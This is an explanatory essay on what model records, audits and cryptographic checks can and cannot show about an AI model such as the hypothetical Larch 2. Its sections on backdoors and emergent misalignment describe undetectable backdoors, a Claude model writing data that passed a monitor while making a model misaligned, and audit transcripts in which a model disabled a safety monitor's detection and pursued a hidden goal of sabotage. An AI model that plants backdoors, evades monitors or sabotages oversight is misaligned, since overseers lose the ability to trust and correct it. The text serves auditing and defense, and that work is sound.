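Suppose the AI Office checked every entry for Larch 2 against the model and found them all correct. The clinic with the scheduling app could then trust the record, but it still would not know whether the chatbot tells a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance or offers a routine appointment. A skeptic about model records would say that better fields cannot provide this information, because no part of the file records the chatbot's behavior in a form that a description could copy.

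SVG's specification defines what each attribute of a drawing does, but no specification defines what each weight in a checkpoint does, even if the checkpoint passes every test in the safetensors library. It would be hard even to specify which weight a definition referred to, because a model's weights can be rearranged in some ways within the file without changing its answers.

### Reordering the hidden units

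Six weights are enough to show this. The network below has two inputs, two *hidden units* (intermediate results that pass from the first layer to the second) and one output:

```
first layer:    2  -1        second layer:    5  -2
                1   3
```

Each row of the first layer produces one hidden unit, and the network replaces any negative result with zero before passing it on. If the inputs are 3 and 1, the hidden units are 2×3 − 1×1 = 5 and 1×3 + 3×1 = 6. The output is 5×5 − 2×6 = 13.

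To swap the hidden units, exchange the two rows of the first layer and the two numbers in the second:

```
first layer:    1   3        second layer:   -2   5
                2  -1
```

The hidden units are now 6 and 5, and the output is −2×6 + 5×5 = 13. The two networks give the same output for every input, because they add the same two products in a different order. Yet each of the six positions in the file now holds a different number. The number of ways to order 1,000 hidden units in a layer has 2,568 digits.

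The size of a weight doesn't reliably show its meaning either. In the original network, doubling the first row to 4 and −2 doubles the first hidden unit's value, and halving that unit's output weight from 5 to 2.5 cancels the effect. The output for the same inputs is still 10×2.5 − 2×6 = 13. An inspector who assumed that large weights were the important ones would reach different conclusions about two networks that do the same thing.

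Changing only the 5 in the original network to −5 lowers the output from 13 to −37. All four versions have the same header, with the same tensor names, types and shapes, so a reader of the header could not pick out the one that behaves differently. Each version has a different hash, but the hashes don't show that three of the networks are equivalent.

Large models have the same freedom, and *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (Koike-Akino, 2026) uses it to make checkpoints smaller. Eight random reorderings of 32 hidden channels in an open-weight Qwen3 model preserved the function of that part of the model, but each shortened the compressed weights by 18 to 92 bytes. A search over a whole model with 135 million weights saved 14,416 bytes out of roughly 208 million without changing the sampled outputs. When Koike-Akino allowed slight changes in behavior, the compressed size of a model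 with 360 million weights fell by 23.3%, while its accuracy on five standard tests changed by less than half a percentage point. Computers round their results, so adding numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The exact equivalence in the small example therefore has to be tested again after a real model is stored.

A format could remove some of this ambiguity by prescribing an order for hidden units. If developers had to sort them by their first weight, the first two versions of the small network would become the same file with the same hash. Sorting would make checkpoints easier to compare, but it would not show what either hidden unit is for.

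### Backdoors and harmless-looking data

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that even a patient inspector with the whole file can fail to find dangerous behavior in a model. The behavior comes from a *backdoor*, a hidden mechanism that lets whoever holds a secret key change the model's output by slightly altering the input. In the paper's example, a bank hires an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. A dishonest company could later sell applicants a service that changes a few digits of an application so that the model approves it. The bank could test the model on thousands of ordinary applications and find nothing wrong.

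The strength of the proof depends on how much access the inspector has to the model. If the bank can only send applications and read the decisions, a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor in any such model. Nobody without the key could feasibly find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ, if the digital signatures used in the construction are secure.

In the other proof, the bank can see the weights, the architecture and the training data, but no efficient program could tell the altered model from an honestly trained one. This proof covers only two simple training methods, one of them for networks with a single hidden layer, and it assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice. Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept and leave other popular training methods as an open question. The proof therefore does not show that Northfield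 could hide a backdoor in a large language model from someone who had the weights.

In the second proof, the dishonest trainer can run the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers that training uses. This is the proof's most awkward part for model records, because every entry about the data, code and architecture could still be true. Publishing all the components listed in the Model Openness Framework would not expose the backdoor either. Outsiders could train a clean model from the published data, but that would not show whether the original was clean.

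Attackers who can only add bad examples to the training data have less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, studied backdoors that reach the model only through the labels on those examples. An attacker can install such a backdoor only if training can teach the model a rule for recognizing the trigger, and a defender can then learn the same rule by running the same training on other examples of the trigger. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

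The defender needs the weights and as many labeled examples of the trigger as the attacker used. The weights do not supply those examples, which usually come from deliberate attempts to break the model or from investigating an incident. Kaneko proves only that defenders can reconstruct a trigger, not that they can notice a backdoor exists. The result is useful to Northfield if it suspects somebody tampered with its newspaper archive. It is much less useful to a customer who distrusts Northfield, since Northfield controls the random numbers and can edit the weights directly.

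Screening the training data can also miss examples that make a model misbehave. When a developer trains a model further on a narrow set of examples, the model sometimes starts to behave badly in unrelated situations, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production would catch data with this effect. They instructed a Claude model to write examples that would pass the monitor and still make a small research model misaligned, and it succeeded when given enough attempts.

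The test was deliberately one-sided. Claude could practice against the monitor, which an outside attacker might not be able to do, and monitoring is only one of Anthropic's several defenses. Nobody deployed the resulting models, and a small research model may be easier to corrupt than a large one. But the experiment undermines the assurance that readers would naturally take from a record that says "screened for harmful content." That statement could be true of every example in a dataset and the model could still turn out misaligned. Balcells Obeso and colleagues cite earlier research in which individually innocuous biographical facts had a similar effect, so an official who read the examples one at a time might find nothing to object to.

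Researchers are also trying to predict the effect of a dataset before training. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) uses such forecasts to decide which examples to remove. But a forecaster needs to see examples from the dataset, so a metadata entry such as "licensed newspaper archive" would not be enough.

### What auditors need

If a description can't settle how a model behaves, somebody has to examine the model. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that the value of an audit depends on what the developer lets the auditor see. They distinguish four kinds of access:

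| Access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to questions of the auditor's choice | Run tests and try to provoke harmful answers |
| Grey-box | Some internal values, such as the probability of each possible next word | Search for harmful answers more efficiently |
| White-box | The weights, and everything the model computes from them | Trace the causes of an answer, train the model further and mount stronger attacks |
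| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results | Trace problems to their source and choose better tests |

Black-box tests can prove that a model fails but not that it never will, because nobody can try every input. They also don't separate a model from the filters around it. A service that refuses to explain how to make a poison may run a model that has learned to refuse, or one that would answer if someone removed the filter. A developer who knows the test questions can train the model to pass the test without fixing the underlying fault.

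Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with political flattery. An auditor wants to know whether a model changes its answers when users mention that they are liberal or conservative. With black-box access, the auditor can only compare the model's answers to sample prompts. White-box access also lets them examine the model's *activations*, the intermediate numbers it computes for a given input. If no program could tell from the activations which side the user had mentioned, the model could not tailor its answers to that side. That would be much stronger evidence against flattery than a few hundred balanced answers.

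White-box access also lets auditors fine-tune a model to see whether it has dangerous abilities that its safety training only suppressed. It helps them find inputs that cause failures, because they can calculate which small changes to an input would push the model toward a bad answer. Researchers have used this method on open models to develop attacks that also worked against closed ones, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.

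There is still a good case for black-box testing. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the minimum for any informative audit, because the auditor receives the answers the system would give in practice. Conclusions drawn from a model's internals still have to be connected to its behavior. Black-box access also carries less risk of leaking the model, and an auditor can use it on a model of any design. This position is compatible with that of Casper and colleagues, who want auditors to have the other forms of access as well. Neither position gives the checkpoint's file format a large role. An auditor who sends questions to Larch 2 does not need to know whether Northfield stores it as safetensors or as a pickle.

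The developer reasonably fears leaks, but other industries let inspectors see valuable secrets. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities. A developer could let auditors work in a secure room, or build an interface that runs their analyses without letting them copy the weights. Such an interface is hard to design because an auditor could reconstruct the weights from some combinations of internal values.

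### How much access auditors get

The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels. The lowest combines black-box access with minimal information and would suit a minor update. The middle level adds access to some internal values and provides substantial information. The highest includes full white-box access and comprehensive information, and would suit models whose abilities have jumped or whose release depends on the evaluation's result.

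They match these levels to three phrases in the code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. On that reading, a developer could meet the "best practice" standard while letting evaluators only ask questions. Evaluators often have little time as well. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside groups, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

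*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes access to model internals, training data and source code as "currently highly limited" and dependent on the developer's discretion. But Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have since given METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. This access included the raw *chains of thought*, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering.

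METR's two most recent reviews of Anthropic show how much the terms can vary, even between one auditor and one company. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published five days earlier, announced that a METR team had started receiving "employee-like access". The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors.

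The public saw only part of what that deeper access produced. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns how much AI is speeding up the company's research, not how a particular model behaves. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR had negotiated the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, so readers know it exists, but they have to trust METR instead of Anthropic.

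Better access does not guarantee a correct finding. Anthropic has published transcripts from audits that exposed sabotage by models. In one, a model asked to repair a crashing safety monitor disabled its detection functions instead of fixing the fault. In another, the model's chain of thought included the phrase "hidden goal to sabotage Anthropic". Anthropic says the work's main limitation is its focus on such overt sabotage, and suggests that future tests use models that underperform more subtly. Casper and colleagues themselves describe white-box and outside-the-box access as necessary but not sufficient for a rigorous audit.

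### Reading meaning from the weights

The skeptic's argument would weaken if researchers could translate weights into statements about how a model behaves. *Interpretability* research tries to explain how a model's internal calculations produce its answers. Much of this research starts from activations, since a weight has an effect only when the model multiplies something by it. Researchers run the model on many inputs and look for activation patterns that accompany a particular idea. By early 2024 they had found evidence of such patterns in language models for places, dates and the truth of a statement. But Casper and colleagues called the methods imperfect and considered thoroughly explaining large models an unsolved problem.

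A more recent project, Activation Oracles, trained language models to answer questions about their own activations in ordinary language, according to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Alignment Science Blog*, a copy of Anthropic's research index. The researchers on the December 2025 project also tested the models on unfamiliar tasks, such as uncovering misalignment that someone had introduced by fine-tuning. An auditor could use such a tool to decide where to look, but its answers can be wrong because they come from a language model. The auditor also has to run the model being examined to get any activations, so the tool does not make a stored checkpoint readable on its own.

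Developers could instead assign meanings to some of the weights before training. Anthropic lists a project from late 2025 that confines dangerous knowledge to a subset of a model's parameters so that developers can easily remove it afterwards. Of all this research, this project comes closest to an SVG specification, because somebody chose what a location in the file is for. A format could have a standard field where developers list the tensors reserved for knowledge about, say, dangerous viruses. To find out whether that knowledge had leaked into other tensors, an auditor would still have to remove the reserved ones and question the remaining model.

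These methods attach meanings to patterns of activity, or to regions of a file that developers set aside in advance, but not to each weight.

### What a record is for

Defenders of model records can accept nearly all of this, because most of the fields are meant to identify a model, list what it was made from and show whether it has changed, not to predict how it will behave.

In the small network, the change from 5 to −5 left the header untouched but changed the hash. A customer who compared hashes would know that earlier test results might no longer apply, but not what the change did. Auditors also need to know when a model has changed. Charnock and colleagues want them to keep access to the version they tested, even after the developer replaces it, so that others can repeat the work. A report on Larch 2 that doesn't identify the checkpoint is of little use once Northfield has updated the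 model.

The backdoor proofs also strengthen the case for recording where a model came from. If no inspection can rule out a backdoor, a buyer has to rely more on who trained the model and how. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a trainer could prove it ran the agreed algorithm correctly, with random numbers that the customer supplied or that several independent computers generated together. Such a proof would take considerably more computation than the training itself, and it would not help a customer who hires a company for its expertise and so has no agreed algorithm to check. For that customer, the producer's name may be the most informative security entry in the record.

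Records can even help people find problems in how a model behaves, though indirectly. Casper and colleagues cite researchers who examined widely used training datasets and found hateful material and images of child abuse that others had overlooked. Searching AIBOMs for those datasets would show which models to test. An auditor who reads that a developer collected its human ratings from an unrepresentative group has reason to check the model for that group's biases.

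A record can also include test results, which do concern behavior. Those results are only as reliable as the tests behind them, so Casper and colleagues want auditors to disclose their methods and the access they had. Without those details, "independently evaluated" could mean a few days of asking the model questions through a public website or a month of testing with access to the weights and training data.

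## Whether outsiders can check a record without seeing the weights

Even if a record of Larch 2 described a month of careful testing, readers outside Northfield would have no weights file to compare it with. Cryptographers and statisticians have found ways to check certain statements about a secret file, but the methods that take little computation prove little about the model, and the more informative ones take a lot of computation or depend on someone who has seen the weights.

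### What a hash fixes

Suppose Northfield publishes the SHA-256 hash of Larch 2 in September 2026, in the field that the G7 list provides, and an official gets access to a checkpoint in 2028. If the hashes match, Northfield cannot have swapped in a better-behaved model when it heard about the inspection. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because Northfield might have retrained the model or only corrected a spelling mistake in the file's metadata.

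Before 2028, outsiders could not tell whether Northfield had hashed its model's weights or a file of random numbers. But the company had to choose the file before it knew who would inspect it, and an inspector could later use the hash to check that the file had not changed. The EU's documentation form loses this advantage by accepting a web address as evidence of an online model's authenticity.

### Signatures and OpenSSF Model Signing

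Unlike a hash on a website, a *digital signature* shows who computed it. The publisher generates two numbers called keys, keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. A program uses the private key to compute a signature for a file, and anyone can use the public key to test whether the signature was made for that file with that private key. Nobody has a practical way to produce a signature that passes this test without the private key.

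If the publisher signs each file in a model release separately, users can mix files from different versions and every signature will still pass, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a standard from the Open Source Security Foundation, covers the whole release with one signature. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, and Red Hat describe the procedure:

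1. The signing program computes a hash of every file in the model's folder and lists the names and hashes in a manifest.
2. It writes the manifest as a statement in a standard format, called in-toto, that other security tools can read.
3. It signs the statement and puts the statement and signature together in an "envelope".
4. It adds what a checker will need, such as the public key or a certificate, and saves everything as one small file beside the model.

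With invented and shortened hashes, the manifest for a small model could contain:

```
config.json                        5d0c...
model-00001-of-00002.safetensors   91be...
model-00002-of-00002.safetensors   c7a4...
tokenizer.json                     08f3...
```

The recipient's program verifies the model by checking the signature on the list of file hashes, then hashing each file and comparing the result with the list. Red Hat tried this on Granite 3.2 2B, an open-weight IBM model. The signed model passed, but after its configuration file was deleted, the program reported "Signature mismatch". The same test would detect a missing piece of a split checkpoint, which the safetensors library cannot detect from the remaining pieces.

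Anyone who steals a private key can sign a malicious model in the publisher's name. OMS therefore also supports Sigstore, a free signing service that doesn't need a permanent key. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the signer logs in and receives a certificate that is valid only long enough to sign one model. Sigstore records each signing in a public log, so a company can notice a signature it did not authorize. Each log entry is timestamped, so Northfield could show that it had committed to Larch 2 by a certain date.

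*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), reports that NVIDIA has signed every model in its NGC catalog this way since March 2025. CoSAI advises developers to sign a model as soon as training ends, since an insider could tamper with it between then and publication.

The signature file is separate from the weights, so Northfield could publish it alone. Anyone could then confirm that Northfield had signed the list of file hashes, but not that the hashes came from a working model.

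CoSAI also wants signatures to cover statements about how a developer made a model or how well it scored on a test. Each statement has the form "model X has property P, as attested by identity A", and the signature proves only that A attested to it. If the statement is false, CoSAI's remedy is that customers trust the signer less in future. Google's *The New Frontier of Security* (2025) similarly acknowledges that signatures and provenance records cannot rule out malicious intent by the developer.

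### A hash tree with four tensors

Anyone checking an ordinary hash needs the entire file. A *hash tree*, or Merkle tree, lets the developer reveal one part of the file and prove that it belongs to the whole.

Take a model with four tensors, A to D, and a toy hash that produces two digits. To combine two hashes, multiply the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, add the results, and keep the last two digits. If the tensors' hashes are 12, 47, 83 and 60, the tree is:

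```
            78
          /    \
        65      69
       /  \    /  \
     12   47  83   60
      A    B   C    D
```

The 65 comes from 3×12 + 7×47 = 365, and the 69 from 3×83 + 7×60 = 669. The top value, or *root*, is 78, from 3×65 + 7×69 = 678. Northfield publishes only the root.

Later, Northfield wants to reveal only tensor C. It hands over C, the hash of D (60), and the combined hash of A and B (65). The checker hashes C and gets 83, combines it with 60 to get 69, and combines 65 with that to get 78. The result matches the published root, so C was in the model. If Northfield had substituted a tensor with the hash 84, the checker would have reached 99 instead. A cheat could easily find collisions in a two-digit hash, but nobody knows how to find them in SHA-256.

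Even for a model with 1,024 tensors, the checker needs only ten hashes, or 320 bytes, besides the revealed tensor. Northfield could use this method to support a statement that it had taken one tensor unchanged from a public model. However, the hashes can identify hidden tensors. If D also came from a public model, anyone could hash that model's tensors and recognize the 60. Developers can prevent this by adding a secret random number to each tensor before hashing it.

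The entries of a record can also be leaves of the tree. Northfield could then show an official the exact parameter count and show a customer only the license, and both could check their entries against the same public root. This would stop the company from quietly giving two officials different answers to the same question, but not from giving both the same false answer.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) applies hash trees to a model's answers. The provider commits to the weights and to the intermediate results of a calculation, then reveals the values along some paths through the network. A proof is about 3.4 megabytes and takes 12 milliseconds to verify. But each proof includes the weights on those paths, so the method doesn't suit a developer who wants to keep the weights secret.

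Even a perfect commitment can't rule out that Northfield wrote false metadata before committing to it, or that it committed to Larch 2 but answers customers with a cheaper model.

### Comparing a service with a reference model

The second gap is easier to test because customers can see the service's answers. They can ask the service and a trusted copy of the model the same questions many times and compare the results.

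Suppose a tester prompts both models for the name of a fruit. The trusted copy answers "apple" 70% of the time and "pear" 30%, and the service answers "apple" 40% of the time and "pear" 60%. Two answers from the trusted copy match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Two answers from the service match with probability 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, and one from each with probability 0.7×0.4 + 0.3×0.6 = 0.46. The test adds the first two figures and subtracts twice the third, which gives 0.18. Two identical models would score 0. In practice, chance produces small differences, so the tester also has to work out how large a score chance could produce, for example by repeatedly shuffling the answers between the two groups and recomputing the score.

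*Model Equality Testing* (2024) uses a test of this kind that compares whole answers character by character. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it detected a typical alteration about three times in four. In tests of 31 commercial services offering Llama models in the summer of 2024, 11 gave different answers from Meta's published weights. A difference does not prove fraud, because a provider may have compressed the weights to save money or changed some setting, and the test doesn't identify the cause.

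*DiFR* (2025) describes a second test, which needs only one answer per prompt from the service but typically 100 from the trusted copy. It ranks the service's answer by how probable it was under the copy. If the models are the same, the ranks over many prompts should be spread evenly. *DiFR*'s own approach is stricter and leaves a dishonest provider much less room to cheat than a test of averages does. A program normally picks each next word using random numbers derived from a starting value called a *seed*. If the service uses a known seed, a checker with the weights can rerun the request and should get almost the same text, with small differences because processors round numbers differently.

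These tests cost little to run, and larger models don't require more questions. The difficulty with Larch 2 is that outsiders have no trusted copy to compare the service with. An auditor who had examined the model in a secure room could save several thousand of its answers, and others could later compare the service's answers with those. The auditor would have to keep the questions secret, or Northfield could recognize them and send only those to the real model. Without an auditor, customers could still compare this month's answers with last month's. They would learn whether the service had changed, but not whether it had ever matched the record.

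### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* would remove the need for a trusted copy. The provider sends its answer with a proof that the committed weights produced it, and the customer can check the proof without learning the weights.

A provider could cheat in a single step out of trillions, so checking a few steps at random would usually miss it. Proof systems solve this by encoding the whole calculation as polynomials. Two different straight lines cross at most once, and two different curves of degree 10 meet at most ten times. If a provider falsely claims that two such curves are the same, and the customer compares them at a point chosen at random from two billion, the provider's chance of escaping detection is at most ten in two billion. The encoding spreads an error in any one step across nearly all the points, so one random check can cover the entire calculation. The provider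 must commit to the curves before it learns which point the customer will choose, and it can do so with a hash tree. Random masking keeps the revealed values from disclosing information about the weights.

Until recently, this was far too slow for large models. The 2024 system zkLLM could take up to 15 minutes to prove one answer from a model with 13 billion parameters. Two systems from November 2026 are much faster. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, which the company developed with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) presents a system with different strengths.

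| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion used per token | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Speed on one processor | About 110 tokens per second | About 44 tokens per second |
| Time compared with an ordinary answer | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of a proof | 19 megabytes | 141 megabytes for 4,096 tokens |
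| Time to check it | 17 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| Covers the random choice of words | No | Yes |

The two teams used different processors and baselines, so the speeds are only roughly comparable. FlashProve's figures come from Pogorelec (2026), *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, and Razzaq (2026), *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*. FlashProve reaches its top speed only by proving 24 requests together, which takes almost four minutes. A single request runs at about 17 tokens per second. Before the first proof, the provider takes about 39 minutes to commit to the weights, and that commitment covers some 16 million requests.

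Proving every answer would be too expensive, at 72 times the normal price, but a provider could prove only some of them. FlashProve can prove an answer after it has been delivered, so customers could choose which ones to question. Proving one request in a thousand would add 7% to 9% to the provider's computing costs. If a provider used a cheaper model for a tenth of its answers, 50 randomly chosen proofs would have a 99.5% chance of exposing it.

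By default, a FlashProve proof covers only the single most likely next token. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but less strictly, and it doesn't detect when the provider has cut the reply short. Each Sable proof covers the whole reply but reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model. Sable is therefore meant for open-weight models until someone adds a layer that keeps the weights secret.

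Each proof also applies to a modified model, because both systems replace the usual decimals with whole numbers to avoid rounding differences. In Solberg's test, the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B picked the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. The whole-number versions of two newer models scored within two percentage points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and school mathematics. If Northfield adopted such a system, it would have to serve the whole-number version to its customers for the proofs to apply to the model they use.

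Other researchers have worked with larger models or with less computation, but with drawbacks. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) applies its method to DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, but the method runs on ordinary processors and is very slow. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves only randomly selected layers. It applies this method to a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, though that result comes from a single run. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) finds that published systems take about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds to prove each token. Where developers reported a slowdown, it ranged from 10 to 1,000 times.

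Customers who rely on these proofs need to trust the cryptography and the software, though not Northfield. FlashProve's developers verified their protocol in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but they don't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the program that runs all match, according to Pogorelec.

The main practical question for a model record is which commitment to publish. In *NanoZK* (2026), a system for much smaller models, the checker compares the commitment in the proof with the model's announced identity. The record is the natural place to announce that identity. A SHA-256 hash of a safetensors file wouldn't work for this comparison, because FlashProve and Sable each compute their own kind of commitment from the whole-number weights. Northfield would have to publish the proof system's commitment as well as the hash, and an auditor would have to confirm that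 both came from the same model. For an open-weight model in Sable, anyone can do this by repeating the conversion.

A proof can also confirm a few of the record's other entries. The checker has to know which calculation the proof covers, including the number of layers and the sizes of the tensors, so Northfield could not present a large model as a small one. It could still make a small model look large by adding layers full of zeros. Northfield would also have to disclose the model's layout to everyone who checked a proof.

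### Secure hardware

A processor can also produce signed evidence of which software it runs, a method called *attestation*, which takes much less computation than proving every step. As the computer starts, the chip hashes each piece of software before it runs, then signs a report of the hashes with a private key that the manufacturer built into it. A customer compares the report with the expected values. If the approved software also hashes the weights when it loads them, the report can link the service to the hash in Northfield's record.

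The chip's extra work doesn't grow with the number of calculations in an answer, so attestation sets no particular limit on model size. But every machine that holds part of a large model would need its own report. Somebody also has to read the approved software to make sure it checks the weights and doesn't forward questions to another computer.

Customers have to trust the chip maker and anyone with physical access to the chip. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that NVIDIA excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the protection it promises for its H100 processors. That exclusion is reasonable when a company rents computers from a cloud provider it trusts. It is a bigger problem here, because Northfield could own the machines and would have a motive to deceive. An inspector could seal the machines or visit them, but outsiders would then have to trust the inspector.

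Some of this work is at an early stage. In June 2025 Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs published a scheme in which a server releases decryption keys only to machines whose software passes the test. They described it as "just a sketch of our research to start a conversation", according to noze.

### Proofs about training data

None of these methods shows what Northfield trained Larch 2 on. To show that directly, Northfield would have to commit to the data and prove every training step. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step for a small image-recognition network. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps would take almost three years.

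Fine-tuning is easier to prove. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers a common shortcut in which the developer keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. With the smaller of two sizes tested, proving a step on 2,048 tokens took about 17 seconds, so 10,000 steps proved one after another would take roughly 47 hours. The final proof for a whole run was 4.1 megabytes, and a laptop could check it in under a fifth of a second. Such a proof can show that the fine-tuning used a committed dataset, but it doesn't show what data the original model was trained on.

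Liang and colleagues prove a result about the model rather than how it was trained. Northfield would first commit to its weights. The auditor would then choose some texts, and Northfield would prove how well the committed model predicts them. The order matters because a developer who knew the texts in advance could train the model to do well on them. The auditor could choose medical questions to test a claimed ability, or an unpublished manuscript to check for memorization, which unusually good predictions would suggest.

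For a model with 13 billion parameters, the main parts of the calculation took 131 seconds to prove on texts of 512 tokens and less than half a second to check. These parts were measured separately, without running the complete system. The auditor must know the architecture but doesn't see the weights. If the model predicted a manuscript poorly, that would not prove the manuscript was absent from the training data, because a model can train on a text without memorizing it.

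A hash tree can provide somewhat better evidence that a document is absent from the training data. Suppose Northfield commits to the hashes of all its training documents in numerical order, and that these are 12, 47, 60 and 83. A novelist's book has the hash 50. Northfield can show that 47 and 60 are adjacent in the list, so the book's hash is not there. But a copy with one extra comma would have a different hash, so this check would not rule it out. The list could also be incomplete, and Northfield would again need a proof of the training run to show that it wasn't.

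None of these proofs can establish what a data entry means. Northfield could prove that it trained on a file with a particular hash, but someone would have to read the file to confirm that it is a newspaper archive, and read the contract to confirm that the publisher agreed to its use.

### Detecting a model's parents from its weights

Lineage is easier to check because further training usually changes the weights only slightly. Independent tests of lineage matter even for public models. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face have no parent listed, and that nobody verifies the parents that developers do list.

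One tool compares a suspect model with a database of 37 well-known base models. It first reads the safetensors headers to locate each tensor, then fetches samples from fixed positions in the main tensors. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it reads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes. This takes about two minutes, and the comparison runs on an ordinary laptop.

The simplest of its four comparisons is *cosine similarity*, which is 1 if two lists of numbers are proportional and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The toy layer in the first chapter had the weights 0.12, −0.80, 0.05, 0.40, 0.33 and −0.27. Rounding each to one decimal place gives 0.1, −0.8, 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and −0.3. Multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the products gives 0.997. Dividing that by the lengths of both lists (the square root of the sum of each list's squares) gives 0.998, even though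 half of the layer's weights changed by more than a tenth of their value.

Bin Adil and Aamir report that a version of Mistral 7B compressed to about four bits per weight scored 0.998 against its parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. The tool read 149 megabytes of the compressed model's 4.4-gigabyte file.

They also tested 15 models whose parents the publishers had documented. They excluded two that the tool was not designed to judge, and it identified the right parent for the other 13. It produced no false positives in 107 comparisons with unrelated models. The sample is small, and they caution that it doesn't prove the tool never errs. One developer had made a model by blending three others. The tool estimated the proportions as 37%, 35% and 29%, and the published proportions were 36%, 34% and 30%.

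Reordering the hidden units can defeat a direct comparison. Swapping the two rows of the toy layer lowers its similarity to the original from 1 to −0.46, even though a matching swap in the next layer keeps the model's answers the same. To catch this, another of the tool's comparisons uses a mathematical summary of each tensor that reordering does not change. A developer could probably still evade the test by retraining the model heavily.

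A developer can train a new model on an older one's answers, which is called *distillation*. This leaves no trace in the weights that such a tool can find, so Northfield could train Larch 2 entirely on answers from another company's model and still pass the check.

*Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting for LLM Similarity Detection and Family Classification* (Wu, Zhao and Wang, 2025) compares how models respond instead of comparing their weights directly. The method adds noise to the inputs of each tensor and calculates the *gradients*, which measure how much a small change in each weight would affect the output. Statistics of these gradients form a fingerprint. The method assigned 58 models to five families with 94% accuracy. Because it identifies a model's family and not its specific parent, it would help to show that a model came from Llama but not from which version.

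Both methods need the weights. Northfield could itself run modelDNA on Larch 2 and publish the result, but outsiders could not tell which file it had tested. An official or auditor with access would have to run the test. It would take minutes, and the tester could publish the verdict without revealing any weights. The database would not include Larch 1, because Northfield never released it, so the tester would need that checkpoint too. If Northfield had published a hash of Larch 1 when training finished, the tester could confirm that the company had handed over the right file.

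## Whether developers publish what is asked, and what a legal duty changes

Most of these checks depend on the developer publishing something, such as a hash or the name of a parent model. Several groups of researchers have measured how much developers disclose, and their results differ, partly because they studied different models and gave credit for different things.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

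The Foundation Model Transparency Index has scored leading AI developers since 2023. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), assessed 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. The indicators cover how a company built its flagship model, the model itself, and how people use it. Two people independently scored each company and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions.

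The average score in Wan and colleagues' edition of the index was 40.69 points, down from 58 in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which was itself up from 37 in 2023. The two latest editions are not directly comparable. Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new indicators, altered 36 and kept only nine unchanged, and they made several indicators stricter. They also added four companies, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which averaged only 21.5 points. The nine companies in both editions lost about 5 or 6 points on average, about a third of the overall fall. The rise from 2023 to 2024 was also partly due to a change in method, since the researchers searched for public information themselves in 2023, while the companies submitted reports in 2024.

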